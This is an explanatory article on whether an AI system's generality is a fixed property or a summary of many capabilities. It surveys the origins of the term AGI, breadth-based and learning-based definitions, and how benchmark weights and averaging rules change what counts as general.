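# Is generality a fixed property of an AI system or a summary of many capabilities?

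## Four meanings of a fixed property, and three views of generality

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is competent at a wide range of tasks, usually judged against human ability. Researchers dispute the exact criterion, and much of the dispute is over the word "general". Calling an AI system "general" may mean that it does many kinds of task, that one mechanism inside it can handle new tasks, or only that a short description fits most of what it does. People also speak of generality as a fixed property of a system, like the mass of a stone, which a good enough test would reveal. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "fixed".

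### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, discusses how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off an arms race. By AGI Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace a human brain at running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious.

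The phrase spread through a different work, a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin, both AI researchers, needed a title for the book around 2002. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. The book came out in 2005 and a conference series followed. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, many of the people involved saw AGI as simply the original goal of AI, and the "G" distinguished it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the name "AI".

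That problem-specific work came to be called "narrow AI", and a chess program is the usual example. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) gives a practical test, which is whether the system can adapt when the task or its setting changes a little. A person would adapt unaided, but someone typically has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system.

Two features of this history still cause trouble. First, the name "AGI" deliberately echoed psychology's *g* (general) factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of what people's scores on different mental tests share. The echo suggests that machines also have a single underlying quantity, which a choice of name cannot establish. Second, the founders never believed in unlimited generality. Goertzel lists "general" among the term's weak points, because every real system will solve some kinds of problem better than others. Wang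 and Goertzel claimed in 2007 that AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", which depends heavily on the qualifications "potential" and "proper experience".

### Tasks, benchmarks and task distributions

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formally defines a task as an environment that the system interacts with and a rule that turns the record of the interaction into a score. One example is a game of chess against a given opponent, scored 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, including resources such as computing power, memory, time, practice examples and outside tools. Observers infer capabilities from what the system does in tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

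A task distribution is a list of possible tasks with a weight or probability for each. Write μ(τ) for the weight of task τ, and Π(τ, A; B) for the score of system A on that task with resources B. For a finite list, Majumdar's measure of generality is then the weighted average

G = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, A; B),

summed over all the tasks. Anyone who reports an average benchmark score is computing something of this kind, often without mentioning the weights. If a benchmark holds twenty algebra questions and five on law, and every question counts equally, algebra counts four times as much as law.

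### Breadth of ability and level of ability

How many kinds of things a system can do is separate from how well it does any one of them. Musser illustrates this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general.

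Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, build the same distinction into a table. Its rows give performance, from "emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better) up to "superhuman", and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The chess program Stockfish sits in the superhuman row of the narrow column. ChatGPT, as it stood in 2023, sits in the general column, in the lowest row that counts as AI. (The calculator lands in a row for things that are not AI at all. Stockfish does the same job in the argument.)

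An average score mixes up generality and capability. A system that gets half marks on each of ten tasks and a system that gets full marks on five and nothing on the other five both average 50 per cent. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) separates the two by sorting problems by difficulty and measuring how much a system's results vary among problems of equal difficulty. The less the results vary, the more general the system. Suppose one system solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while another does the same up to difficulty 2. Both have maximum generality, but the first is more capable.

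Under that measure, a machine that solves only the easiest problem of every kind is, oddly, perfectly general. Morris and colleagues avoid this by counting only tasks on which a system reaches a target level, but then a stricter target makes the same system narrower. So breadth and level are distinct, but measuring breadth this way requires choosing a level first.

### Three views of what "general" describes

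On the breadth view, a system is general if it performs well on enough kinds of task, however it does so. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should concern capabilities rather than processes, partly because results are easier to measure than inner workings. A record of broad success is only limited evidence of how the system will do on a new task, such as a board game invented last week. If the game resembles a random draw from the pool that supplied the test tasks, the chance of success is roughly the share of those tests that the system passed. If the game comes from outside that pool, the record alone gives no particular reason to expect success or failure. Morris and colleagues partly address this by including the ability to learn new skills among the required tasks, so that testers can check it like any other.

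On the mechanism view, a system is general if one learning or reasoning process produces its many abilities. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, describes general intelligence as the domain-independent skills needed to acquire domain-specific knowledge. The online reference entry *general intelligence* gives a fuller argument, starting from a comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Humans are better at shipbuilding, smithing and spear-fighting, although evolution did not give them a separate instinct for each. The tasks must therefore share some mental work that is not visible. An ancient Greek who knew nothing of the brain would have thought captaining a ship and working at an anvil were unrelated trades, though both require controlling movement and correcting errors in real time.

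Someone who holds this view expects an AI to succeed at the new board game wherever the game uses the shared process, however strange the game looks. The entry gives the example of an AI that can drive blue cars, which is a tiny step from driving red ones because the work is nearly identical. Damage to the process should also hurt many abilities together, and improvements should spread. How far the process extends is an open question. According to the entry, specialised methods are sometimes enough, since programs became superhuman at Go without general intelligence. Humans' advantage over chimpanzees may also, by the entry's account, come from an unknown number of new algorithms, larger brains and other resources. The comparison with chimpanzees is decent evidence that different tasks share some of the same work, but much weaker evidence that a single process is responsible.

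On the summary view, "general" is a coarse description of trends across many different behaviours. The essay *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* asks whether anything remains after we list every ability that AI companies want from AGI and take the list away. "General" is comparable to a cost-of-living index, which people sensibly use to set wages even though no single thing sets both rents and the price of bread. Someone who holds this view would use the trend to make a rough forecast about the board game. A system that beats another on most tasks will probably beat it here too, but this forecast will sometimes be wrong, and it deserves less trust for a system built in an unfamiliar way.

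Wide success on familiar tasks is consistent with all three views, so it cannot show which is right. The same essay compares a system that has 1,000 skills and no transfer (improvement on one kind of task caused by learning another) with a system that has 100 skills, each of which extends to slightly unfamiliar domains. The first system would score higher on a test drawn only from the 1,000 skills. Goertzel thought the language models of 2023 were a real example of this problem. He considered them "closed-scope" systems, limited to the kinds of task found on the internet, and thought users mistook them for general systems because that scope is wider than any one person's.

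### Four senses of "fixed"

A fixed property might be one that doesn't depend on which tasks the tester chooses, one that has a single cause, one that a system has entirely or not at all, or one that stays stable as systems change. A property can be fixed in one of these senses but not another, as the calculator shows.

Suppose an office has a list of 100 jobs. Ninety are arithmetic once a clerk has keyed in the figures, and ten are letters to write, so a calculator can do 90 of them. The office next door has 10 arithmetic jobs and 90 letters, so the same calculator can do only 10. Its breadth therefore depends on the list. Its ability is still highly unified in the causal sense, because one circuit does all the arithmetic, and every arithmetic job fails if that circuit fails. The ability is also stable, since the calculator will do next year exactly what it does now. Its breadth is a matter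 of degree, because the share of jobs it can do may fall anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent and becomes a yes or a no only when someone sets a pass mark. A bundle of 100 separate programs, one for each kind of job, would do every job in both offices, so its breadth would be the same on both lists, but the programs would share no mechanism.

#### Independent of the choice of tasks

Definitions and mathematics bear most directly on this sense, because it is a claim about all possible task lists, which no experiment can cover. Majumdar argues that no notion of AGI is independent of a task distribution, and that a statement that omits the distribution and the resources is undefined rather than false. Experiments can still help by showing whether the ranking of the same systems changes under different weights.

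Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed on this point in 2025. LeCun denied that general intelligence exists, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the tasks it learns. He used "general" to describe an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

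LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They point to Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is hopeless against an ordinary chess program. The example is weaker than it looks because it concerns how well humans play chess, not how many kinds of thing they can learn. Their stronger argument is that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Hassabis could accept this, because he allows unlimited resources and they do not. In Majumdar's notation, the two sides use different values for B.

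#### Produced by a single cause

Test scores alone are poor evidence here. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* notes, in summarizing current objections, that passing a benchmark cannot show how a system solved the problem. Scores that rise and fall together across many tests are some evidence of a unified capacity, but *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that overlapping demands among the tasks could produce the same pattern without one.

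Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance over all three sports. The second trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third assumes that skill at each sport comes from a hidden "athletic intelligence", but Dhar and colleagues say that no finite set of hidden numbers can capture the sports' conflicting demands. The example shows that one can aim at breadth without assuming a common trait, but their claim about hidden numbers goes too far. Their definition allows a list of any finite length, so three numbers, one for skill at each sport, would fit perfectly. The idea of a common cause has content only if a few hidden quantities account for performance on many tasks, and how few has to be determined from data.

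Interventions give better evidence. Researchers can train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improves on others, or disable part of it and see which abilities fail.

#### All-or-nothing

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a view on which a system either is an AGI or is not, and its capabilities rise sharply once it becomes one. Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" makes the milder claim that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from building narrow ones. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead treats generality as a matter of degree. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes François Chollet, the author of a well-known measure of machine intelligence, as calling generality a spectrum.

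If generality is all-or-nothing, there should be a gap between narrow and broad systems. Successive systems that fill in that range would count against the claim, while a sudden jump in breadth during training, accompanied by jumps in related abilities, would support it. The jump has to appear in the underlying scores, since a pass mark will make a smooth rise look sudden. A court or company sometimes has to rule that a system is or is not general, but this doesn't support the claim, because people often draw legal lines through continuous quantities, as they do with the age of majority.

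#### Stable as systems change

Here, a single system changes when its developer trains it further or connects it to new tools. Musser notes that language models can now call on other computational modules to cover their weak spots, so a product can handle a wider range of tasks while its underlying model stays the same. Evidence on this kind of stability comes from testing the same system before and after the change, with a record of what the developer added.

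The population of systems also changes, so a pattern found among one year's models may not hold among the next year's. To find out, researchers have to repeat the analysis on later models and correct for the tendency of newer and larger models to be better at nearly everything. If a general factor disappears after that correction, it may have been measuring little more than release date and size.

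## Definitions that count tasks or abilities

Anyone who defines AGI by breadth has to choose the tasks, a pass mark and a way of combining the results. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which leaves all three choices open. Other researchers have tried to state their choices explicitly, which makes it easier to see how much the final score depends on them.

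### Economically valuable work

The word "most" in OpenAI's definition needs a unit. Imagine an economy of eight clerks who earn $20,000 each and two surgeons who earn $200,000 each, all working the same hours. A machine that outperforms only the clerks can do 80 per cent of the work measured by hours, but 29 per cent measured by pay. The definition allows either measure. Weights based on pay would also shift as AI spreads. If machines start translating documents for almost nothing, translation becomes a smaller part of what people pay for, and a system's ability to translate perfectly counts for less.

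People who build tests of valuable work have to decide which tasks to include. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, argue that it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the best models earn high returns, so they test chip design, quantitative trading and nine other fields, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 per cent in November 2026. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but the benchmark cannot show whether a system outperforms people at "most" work, because it leaves out large parts of the economy.

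Economic value is also a poor measure of breadth. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. Conversely, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions. OpenAI now talks less about AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 are more concerned with the present than the company's 2018 charter was.

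### Levels of performance and breadth

The table by Morris and colleagues compares AI systems with people. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than every human.

The performance scale is fairly fine-grained, but the breadth scale has only two steps, narrow and general. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks. A range can be any size, so it is odd to have only two steps. A system that can only write software, draft contracts and read X-rays has no natural place in the table. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle a diverse set of tasks across several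 domains.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel go further in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and grade generality on five levels. A regulator using their scale could record that a system has become broader without declaring it general, but would still have to decide what counts as a separate domain. A legal assistant looks broader if tax law and contract law count as two domains than if they count as one. Whether a scale has two, three or five levels mostly affects how finely it reports breadth, and someone has to supply the list of tasks it is based on.

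### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues do supply a list of abilities. They define an AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they draw on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by statistically analysing test scores. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is a co-author. The theory divides cognition into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each of which contains narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities, weight each at 10 per cent, and treat a total score of 100 per cent as AGI.

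| Ability | Example of what a test asks for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 or 5 |
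| Long-term memory storage | Recall the draft a user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57 or 58** |

The two totals for GPT-5 differ because the paper lists two different scores for working memory. The summary table lists 5 points, which brings the total to 58. The detailed results add up to 4 points (2 for text, none for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining the senses), which brings the total to 57. Both totals appear in the same version of the paper, and the project's website lists 57.

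The tasks within each ability are also weighted. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points and calculus is worth 2. Working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses is worth only 1, although it is perhaps the closest task on the list to learning an unfamiliar game by playing it. GPT-5 therefore lost only 1 point for scoring zero on it. Someone who thinks generality consists mainly of learning new things would weight the tasks very differently.

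Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of "capability contortions", their term for using a system's strengths to cover its weaknesses. A model with no lasting memory can keep a whole project in its context window, the text it can attend to at one time, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. They think these workarounds create a false impression of breadth, and that relying on the context window takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

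In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, and testing the model alone would not show how the product performs. Burnell and colleagues might therefore count a chatbot's saved notes about its users as memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would not.

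The published scores date from October 2025, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models have improved at some of the relevant skills. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and infer what it is supposed to do. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Hendrycks and colleagues count the skill behind the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, so a new grading would probably raise the score for that ability. Any change to the zero for memory storage is harder to predict because it depends on which workarounds the grader accepts.

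Adam Khoja, a co-author, expects ordinary research and engineering to close the remaining gaps. In a note on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gave a 50 per cent chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He said the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast.

### Averages that hide gaps

A total score hides which abilities earned the points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging rule because it lets excellence in one ability make up for the complete absence of another.

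The generalised mean is a family of averages that differ in how much they allow this. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, it is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. At lower values of p, weak scores pull the result down further. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p goes towards minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest score, so higher scores no longer help.

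Suppose a system scores 0.6 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 0.6 + 0) / 10 = 0.54, but its geometric mean is 0, because any product that includes a zero is zero. A second system that scores 0.54 on all ten abilities has a mean of 0.54 by both rules. Whether the two systems count as equally general therefore depends on the choice of rule, and no further testing would settle it. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If the first system's score on the tenth ability improves from 0 to 0.1, its arithmetic mean rises only to 0.55, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.50.

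Instead of choosing one value of p, Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of M(p) divided by the width of the range. A single zero score would make M(p) zero for every p at or below 0, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. For the 58 per cent version of GPT-5's scores, M(p) is 58 per cent at p = 1, 50 per cent at p = 0.5, 16 per cent at p = 0, and close to zero at p = −0.5 and p = −1. The average over the whole range is 24 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4.

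The 16 per cent figure is an artefact of replacing the zero with one millionth. The geometric mean would be 0 if the zero were kept, and 31 per cent if it were replaced with one thousandth. The overall figure is less sensitive to the replacement, since keeping the zero lowers it only from 24 to about 22 per cent.

Most of the fall from 58 to 24 comes from one ability, long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scores zero. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30 per cent on this ability and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be 61 per cent, just 3 points higher than GPT-5's. Putting the same scores into Fourati's formula gives about 55 per cent, more than double GPT-5's result. The two rules nearly agree without the zero, so for a profile like GPT-5's, the coherence-based measure mainly penalises a total failure and depends much less on how even the other nine scores are.

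A total failure matters more for some abilities than for others. Someone who cannot judge musical pitch can live a normal life, but a person unable to form new memories needs constant help. Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, which lowers GPT-5's auditory processing score from about 60 per cent to nearly 0 because the model scores zero on rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words. A tone-deaf person with otherwise perfect hearing would also score close to zero under this rule. If a tester divides the abilities finely enough, nearly everyone will score zero on at least one part.

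Fourati supports the measure by noting that it is closer than the arithmetic mean to models' scores on some hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24 per cent on the measure is nearer to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale and a harder or easier test would have produced a different match. The case would be convincing if, across many models, the measure predicted success on new tasks better than a plain average.

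A definition can also avoid averaging across abilities. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring a system by its worst result in each family of abilities and requiring every family's score to pass a threshold before the system reaches a given level. Burnell and colleagues propose publishing a profile that compares the system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties. A profile shows the differences between abilities, but deciding whether a system is general still requires a rule for interpreting the profile.

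### Who chooses the list, the weights and the people

An advantage of the CHC list is that it long predates the argument about AGI, so nobody designed it to make a particular AI system pass or fail. But people who start from the theory still end up with different lists. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew's version of the theory contains 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues drop six that are physical or sensory. They say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

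*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about bodies. It keeps five domains and gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight because the body is important in human cognition. A chatbot with no body and perfect scores in the other four domains would get 50 per cent.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, drawn more widely from psychology and neuroscience, but the two lists differ. Attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) are each separate faculties in theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues count working out what other people believe as part of reasoning, where it is worth 2 points. They also give speed 10 points, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately from the faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

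The score also depends on the weights. By the higher total, GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 29 of the 70 for everything else. It would score 69 per cent if those three abilities counted for half of the total, and about 50 per cent if they counted for 15 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that borrowing an established theory fixes the domains but leaves many choices to the people applying it, including how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the results.

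The choice of people to compare an AI with is as important as the choice of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to a "well-educated adult" in their definition, but they explain that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, which is more than having a degree. Their sample questions include an integral, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture, and many graduates would lose points. An AI could therefore match a typical well-educated adult, as the definition requires, and still score below the 100 per cent that is supposed to represent that level.

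Burnell and colleagues complain that existing measures, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This is a clear improvement, though it does not settle how high the bar should be. They describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figure is higher. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in eleven.

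The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to definitions that require AGI to do anything that any human can do. Such a definition demands Einstein's ability in physics along with the best human performance in every other field. No person meets that standard, even though people are the standard example of general intelligence. The essay proposes less demanding definitions, from "baby AGI", which can solve new problems at a level well within the human range, to "strong AGI", which can do whatever an average person can do on a computer. Systems that match or exceed the best humans would count as superintelligence.

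One reader replied that a definition which includes most humans is the bad one, because humanity's power comes from things most people cannot do. Anyone who has read for years that AGI could be dangerous will expect the term to mean something that powerful. This is a good reason to keep a high threshold for judging danger, but not for measuring generality, because a test that every human fails measures excellence rather than breadth.

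Another reader raised a harder problem. Most people do not know the rules of chess, so an AGI that has to match only the median person need not be able to play. Yet it would be strange to call a system general if it could not learn the game. The reader suggested comparing AI with a median person who has had a month of training in each task. The essay's author broadly agreed, and added that the AI should get the same training. Such a definition would need to specify how much training the person and the AI receive, as well as a list of tasks and a percentile.

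### What an explicit list is good for

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the descriptions in their list are clear enough for anyone to grade a system, publish the result and let others judge whether the grading was fair, though they do not claim that the list is the only reasonable one. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd likewise prefers the list to DeepMind's earlier, vague requirement that a system handle a "wide range" of tasks.

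The dispute over GPT-5's score supports them. Because the component scores were public, Fourati could apply a different average, and a reader can trace the difference between 57 and 58 per cent to a single point for working memory. Nobody could do the same with "most economically valuable work" until someone had chosen the work and the weights.

It also helps that Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, because a benchmark becomes less useful as models master it. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced three of the ten tests in its index, largely because the best models had mastered them. A model's score on such an index can change even if the model has not. With a list of tasks, testers can add harder questions about the same ability, though an unchanged system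 may then score lower if the grader is stricter.

A list of abilities can be open to dispute and still be incomplete. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* describes a language model that made a requested change and then, when asked, said the change was not a good idea. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the haircut you requested and then tells you it looks awful. Its author thinks such models lack something that most people have, but finds it hard to say what. A defender of the list can reply that a missing ability should be added as soon as someone can describe a test for it. Until then, a system could score 100 per cent and still lack that ability.

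People who favour explicit lists do not always use the same one. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived but did not define it. According to AGI Society, Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, responded by pointing to a different list. He had drawn up this list of ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success on any eight would count as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail two completely and still pass.

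## Definitions by learning ability or a common mechanism

A developer who knows which ten tasks are on a list can prepare a system for those ten, and the system may then pass them all but fail an eleventh. Critics of lists think "general" should refer to what such a system lacks, which might be the ability to learn the eleventh task or a single mechanism that would handle all eleven.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sorts definitions of AGI into four families:

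- Task-breadth definitions ask whether a system can perform any intellectual task that a person can. A very large collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting them.
- Capability-ensemble definitions list abilities such as memory, planning and language. Having every item on the list may not amount to general intelligence.
- Task-transfer definitions ask whether a system can learn any task a person can learn, given a reasonable amount of experience. People disagree about what counts as learning, for instance when a chatbot picks up a rule from examples in its prompt.
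- Unifying-mechanism definitions require one underlying process that produces all the abilities. The proposed processes are often impossible to compute or too abstract to test.

A system could learn quickly by using many separate mechanisms, so the claim that it learns well and the claim that it has a single mechanism need separate evidence.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the best-known definition based on learning. It defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are whatever the system has built in before it starts on a task. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training examples reveal.

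Chollet measures all three with algorithmic information theory, in which the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is a weighted average of these contributions. Suppose two systems reach the same skill, 1, at a new board game with a difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs 0.1 of experience and the other needs 0.9. The first earns 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and the second earns 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, although they now play equally well. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game earns nothing, because no position is new to it.

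The formula is meant to stop developers from getting a high score by writing their own knowledge into a program or supplying more training data, both of which can raise its skill. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. It would be no better at handling unfamiliar situations, because that depends on how it measures nearness and not on how much it has stored.

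OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is an example of skill gained through extensive training rather than efficient learning. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting access, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

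Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that also help with other tasks. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet would credit the intelligence to the engineers who wrote the program, and regards the program itself as no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

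Chollet also grades how far a system's abilities extend beyond what it has already encountered. Telling cats from dogs in new photographs is local generalisation. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would show broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that resemble earlier ones only abstractly, and Chollet reserves "generality" for doing this across the range of tasks that people encounter. This definition is based on learning rather than skill, but it still depends on the chosen range of tasks, and Chollet calls the value of one range over another entirely subjective.

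*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) goes further, concluding from the definition that a more intelligent system is also more generally intelligent. This does not follow, because a system can raise its average by learning faster at tasks it could already learn, without being able to learn anything new. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

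The definition is also hard to apply. There is no general way to compute the length of the shortest program, and a tester needs to know what a system learned beforehand. In 2019 Chollet thought deep-learning models were much like the lookup table. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the benchmark Chollet proposed in the same paper, is hard to reconcile with that description of current models. But without an account of the model's earlier training, a tester cannot tell from its score how efficiently it learns.

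### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that Chollet treats intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment in which someone judges the result. Bennett writes this as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware and f₃ the environment. For example, a program that cooks a sauce well with a good robot arm may burn it with a clumsy one. Measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program raises a similar problem, because that length depends on the machine that interprets the program.

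As an alternative, Bennett builds on the work of Pei Wang, one of the early AGI researchers, who defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Wang's reasoning program, NARS, works on the assumption that its knowledge and resources are never sufficient, so it draws conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more arrives. Under this definition, a machine with unlimited time that solved every problem by trying all possible answers would show no intelligence. Wang's definition therefore includes scarcity, which Hassabis sets aside.

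Bennett counts system A as more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can and at least one more. This avoids assigning weights to tasks, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. For example, if one system can translate Welsh but not play bridge, and another can do the reverse, neither is more adaptable.

Bennett defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to decide which questions matter, plan and perform useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Science is a sensible choice because much of it involves problems nobody has yet worked out. It is also quite a demanding standard, since many people who learn well could not do a scientist's work.

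The definition does not require a single mechanism. Bennett expects an artificial scientist to combine search and approximation. Search constructs a solution step by step within given rules, while approximation adjusts a model until its outputs roughly fit the data. The Go program AlphaGo already used both, with neural networks estimating which moves were likely to win and a search exploring the sequences that might follow.

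### A few insights or many tools

Whether general intelligence has a common core was central to a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might produce AGI, while Hanson expected it to need a great many separate tools and improvements. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki entry on the dispute, frames the question as whether intelligence is a single technology, like a car, or a name for a collection of technologies, like a city.

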